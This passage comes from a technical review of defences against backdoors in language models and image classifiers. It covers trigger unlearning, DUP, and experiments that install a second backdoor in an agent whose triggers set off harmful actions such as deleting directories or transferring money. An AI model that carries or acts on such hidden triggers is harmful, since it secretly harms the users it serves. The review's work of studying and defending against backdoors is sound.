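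A defender who recovers only part of a trigger can wrongly conclude that unlearning removed the backdoor. In an invented example, suppose an ordinary input has a score of −3 for the target output, and the trigger has two features that each add 4. The full trigger gives a score of 5, or a 99% chance of the target output. Either feature alone gives a score of 1, or 73%, so a search might recover only the first. If unlearning reduces that feature's effect to zero, the recovered trigger has only a 5% chance of producing the target output, but the attacker's full trigger still has a 73% chance because it includes the second feature.

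#### Unlearning in language models

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for training a language model on data that may be poisoned. The defender first trains only the token embeddings and looks for tokens whose embeddings change by an unusually large amount, because the model learns a trigger faster than it learns the ordinary task. The defender then overwrites the parts that changed most with values from the padding token, which carries no meaning, and fine-tunes the model on a little clean data.

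In BERT models, this method brought the attack success rate below 10% on three datasets when the trigger was an inserted word or sentence. It also reduced the success of style and syntax triggers, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to frequent words such as "when" and "if". Consistent with this, Zeng and colleagues found that "when you" can partly activate a syntax backdoor. The method requires the poisoned data, so a developer who has only the finished model can't use it.

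*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models already in use. A detector flags inputs that produce unusual internal activity. The defender then trains an adapter to make the model's answers to those inputs differ as much as possible from its original ones, while keeping its answers to clean inputs correct. Hu and colleagues report that, on BERT, BART and two models with 3 billion parameters, DUP greatly reduced the attack success rate while maintaining accuracy on clean inputs.

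An answer that differs from the attacker's is correct when there are only two possible labels, but with more labels the model could move from one wrong answer to another. Training it on the correct answers would avoid this, but someone would have to supply them.

The detector also limits unlearning. It missed 6% of triggered inputs on average, but 44% for a syntax trigger in BERT models trained on SST-2. It also flagged 6% of clean inputs, so if triggers are rare, the adapter would mostly learn to change correct answers. The defender also has no triggered inputs to train on until somebody uses the trigger.

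### Installing a known backdoor and unlearning it

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method that needs neither the original trigger nor an input that contains it. The defender adds a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to unlearn it in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. Both steps use examples with a trigger, so this isn't clean fine-tuning, and the results aren't evidence of what ordinary training does.

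The experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B, as an agent that handles simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. The triggers were the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, and formal wording. They were meant to set off actions such as deleting a directory or transferring money. The researchers also trained the model to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before it acted, so that they could count how often it detected a trigger separately from how often it carried out the action.

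The next table shows what happened to the original backdoor after the defender installed the second one, but before any unlearning.

| Outcome | Criterion | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | ASR below 5%, trigger usually not recognised | 56 |
| Rerouted | ASR of 5% or less, trigger recognised at least half the time | 19 |
| Partly kept | Mostly an ASR between 5% and 50% | 10 |
| Kept | ASR of 50% or more | 15 |
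| Second backdoor failed to install | | 15 |

Huang and colleagues summarise this as 115 experiments in which the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The counts add up to 115 only if they include the 15 experiments in which the second backdoor failed to install, so the figures 56, 19, 10 and 15 are percentages of the 100 in which it worked. The first step erased the original backdoor in 49% of all 115 experiments.

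The old trigger produced the new backdoor's action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases called "rerouted", although the name suggests that it did so in all of them. In the other 11, the model usually recognised the old trigger but didn't take the old action, and most of the time it didn't take the new one either. In some of the cases counted as erased, the recognition phrase had disappeared but the old trigger still produced the new action.

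In their introduction, Huang and colleagues describe the defender's backdoor as having a harmless action, in which case rerouting would do little harm. But in their experiments, both backdoors used actions from the same list of harmful actions. The results therefore show how two harmful backdoors interact, and a harmless action might be easier or harder to install over an existing backdoor.

When both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations or two languages, the model never fully kept the original backdoor. But triggers of the same type also shared a recognition phrase, which probably helped the new backdoor overwrite the old one. An attacker's backdoor wouldn't normally include a recognition phrase, let alone the same one as the defender's, so installing one backdoor of each type may work less well against a real attacker than this result suggests.

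Whether the original backdoor survived also depended on the examples used to plant it. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the first step and replanted them using examples written by a different model. All five worked perfectly once replanted, but the first step now erased four of them. This was a small test, but it shows that an erasure rate of 56% isn't a fixed property of the method.

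The first step also trained the model for two more epochs, and half of the examples were ordinary. This extra training, rather than the second backdoor, may have caused some of the erasure. A comparison with two epochs on clean data alone would help separate the two effects.

#### The unlearning step

Huang and colleagues trained the model to unlearn the second backdoor in two ways. In one, the model learned to complete the user's task and ignore the trigger. In the other, it learned to say it had recognised the trigger, refuse the harmful action and continue with the task.

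Training the agent to ignore the trigger left the original backdoor with an attack success rate (ASR) below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to refuse did so in 14 of 18. The 95% intervals for these proportions are about 78% to 99% and 55% to 91%, so the difference could be due to chance. Training to ignore the trigger lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 4 percentage points.

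These counts overstate the effect of unlearning, because in many runs the original backdoor no longer worked after the first step, and the 21 of 22 with a low final ASR include such runs. Huang and colleagues do report that unlearning erased almost all of the backdoors that were still active.

#### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker could also plant more than one backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained models with two, three or four, then installed an unrelated one. The new backdoor erased 28 of the 78 original ones (36%), compared with 56% for backdoors planted alone. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partly kept. Several of the 78 came from the same model, so the difference is less certain than it would be with 78 independent cases.

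Unlearning the defender's backdoor then brought the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly, which also brought 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models below 5%.

The eight surviving backdoors show why it is risky to stop looking after finding one trigger. Knowing the trigger based on internet addresses helped least. In one model, a backdoor triggered by French requests still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% after the internet-address trigger was unlearned.

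### Lost behaviour and lost recognition

A model can stop carrying out the attacker's action but still recognise the trigger. In the experiments on agents, after Huang and colleagues trained the model to refuse, the second backdoor's attack success rate was close to zero. But its recognition rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model wrote the recognition phrase, was still 100%. This is expected because the training examples taught the model to announce the trigger. The result shows that recognition can persist without the action, but not that it usually does after other kinds of retraining.

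Huang and colleagues looked for signs that the model recognised a trigger without saying so. They used the J-lens, a method that estimates which words each layer's activity makes more likely. The backdoor they examined transferred money when the user's internet address fell in a certain range. Before unlearning, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. Afterwards, the model gave its normal answer to the same address and ordinary words dominated the final layers, but some of the trigger-related words were still among the ten most favoured.

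This is weak evidence that the model still recognised the trigger. In the backdoored model, trigger-related words were also prominent when the address was harmless, and only the last layer turned the output back to normal. The words that remained after unlearning might therefore appear for any address. Comparing triggered and harmless addresses in the retrained model would show whether they do. The J-lens also depends on a set of sample texts, which here came from the data used to plant and remove the backdoors. This may have made such words more likely to appear.

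#### How quickly a backdoor comes back

Another way to look for remnants is to measure how quickly a retrained model learns the same backdoor again. In one test by Sha and colleagues, super-fine-tuning cut the attack success rate of a BadNets backdoor from 95.4% to 7.3%. Further training on poisoned data brought it back to 93.5% within two epochs, while a model that never had the backdoor needed seven epochs to reach a similar level.

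In a 2024 paper, Min and colleagues applied a version of this test to five retraining methods, including FT-SAM and FST. All five had reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to a very low level. The researchers then trained each model for five epochs on 1,000 pictures, a few of which contained the trigger, and the backdoors returned quickly. ASR rose by an average of about 85 percentage points in models treated with FST and 82 in those treated with a pruning method called ANP. Clean models given the same training did not learn the backdoor.

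Part of the backdoor must therefore have remained in the retrained models. A separate test made small changes to triggered pictures without changing the weights. These changes raised the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 66 percentage points in the retrained models but had little effect on clean models.

After unlearning with the exact trigger, by contrast, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 rose only from 1.3% to 2.2% over the five epochs. This doesn't prove that unlearning left no trace of the backdoor, because training the model to give correct answers to inputs with that trigger could have made the opposite harder to learn. The clean models are a better standard for comparison because they were never trained on the trigger.

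Min and colleagues also mixed the weights of each retrained model with those of the backdoored model it came from:

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ_backdoored + t θ_retrained

The mixture is the retrained model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. After unlearning with the exact trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other methods, ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half. Min and colleagues conclude that those methods leave the retrained model too close to the backdoored one.

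They therefore developed path-aware minimisation (PAM), which unlearns a recovered trigger but computes each gradient at a point part of the way back to the backdoored weights. The model then has to give correct answers at that point too, which pushes it further from the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, PAM left an average attack success rate of 2.2%, which rose to only 4.6% in the relearning test. Ordinary unlearning had given poor protection with the same kind of recovered trigger, so an imperfect trigger can still be useful.

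PAM did less well on Tiny ImageNet, an image dataset with 200 classes. ASR rose from 1.6% to 7.5% after relearning, although Min and colleagues write that the average stayed below 4.5% on all three datasets. Clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%.

The relearning tests used pictures with both the trigger and the target label. Clean data contain no such examples, so the results don't show that a suppressed backdoor will return during ordinary fine-tuning. The risk is greater for developers who keep training on data from outsiders, because a few poisoned examples could restore the backdoor. The tests covered only image classifiers, and a language model might keep more or less of a backdoor after retraining.

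### No successes in 100 trials

Even a test with the right trigger can miss a weak backdoor. Suppose a retrained model gives the target output on none of 100 triggered inputs. If the true ASR is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^100. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the true ASR is below about 3%. Even a rate that low matters if an agent encounters the trigger repeatedly. For larger tests with no successes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

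The limit applies only to the trigger as tested. After clean fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter coding agent gave the target output in 0 of 100 trials when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, but in 8 of 100 when it appeared at a random point.

The limit also doesn't cover any other trigger. With the method of Huang and colleagues, a developer can check whether the second backdoor is gone, but not whether the original is. The second backdoor ended with an attack success rate of 2% or less in all 40 unlearning runs, but in five of them the original still worked at least 5% of the time.
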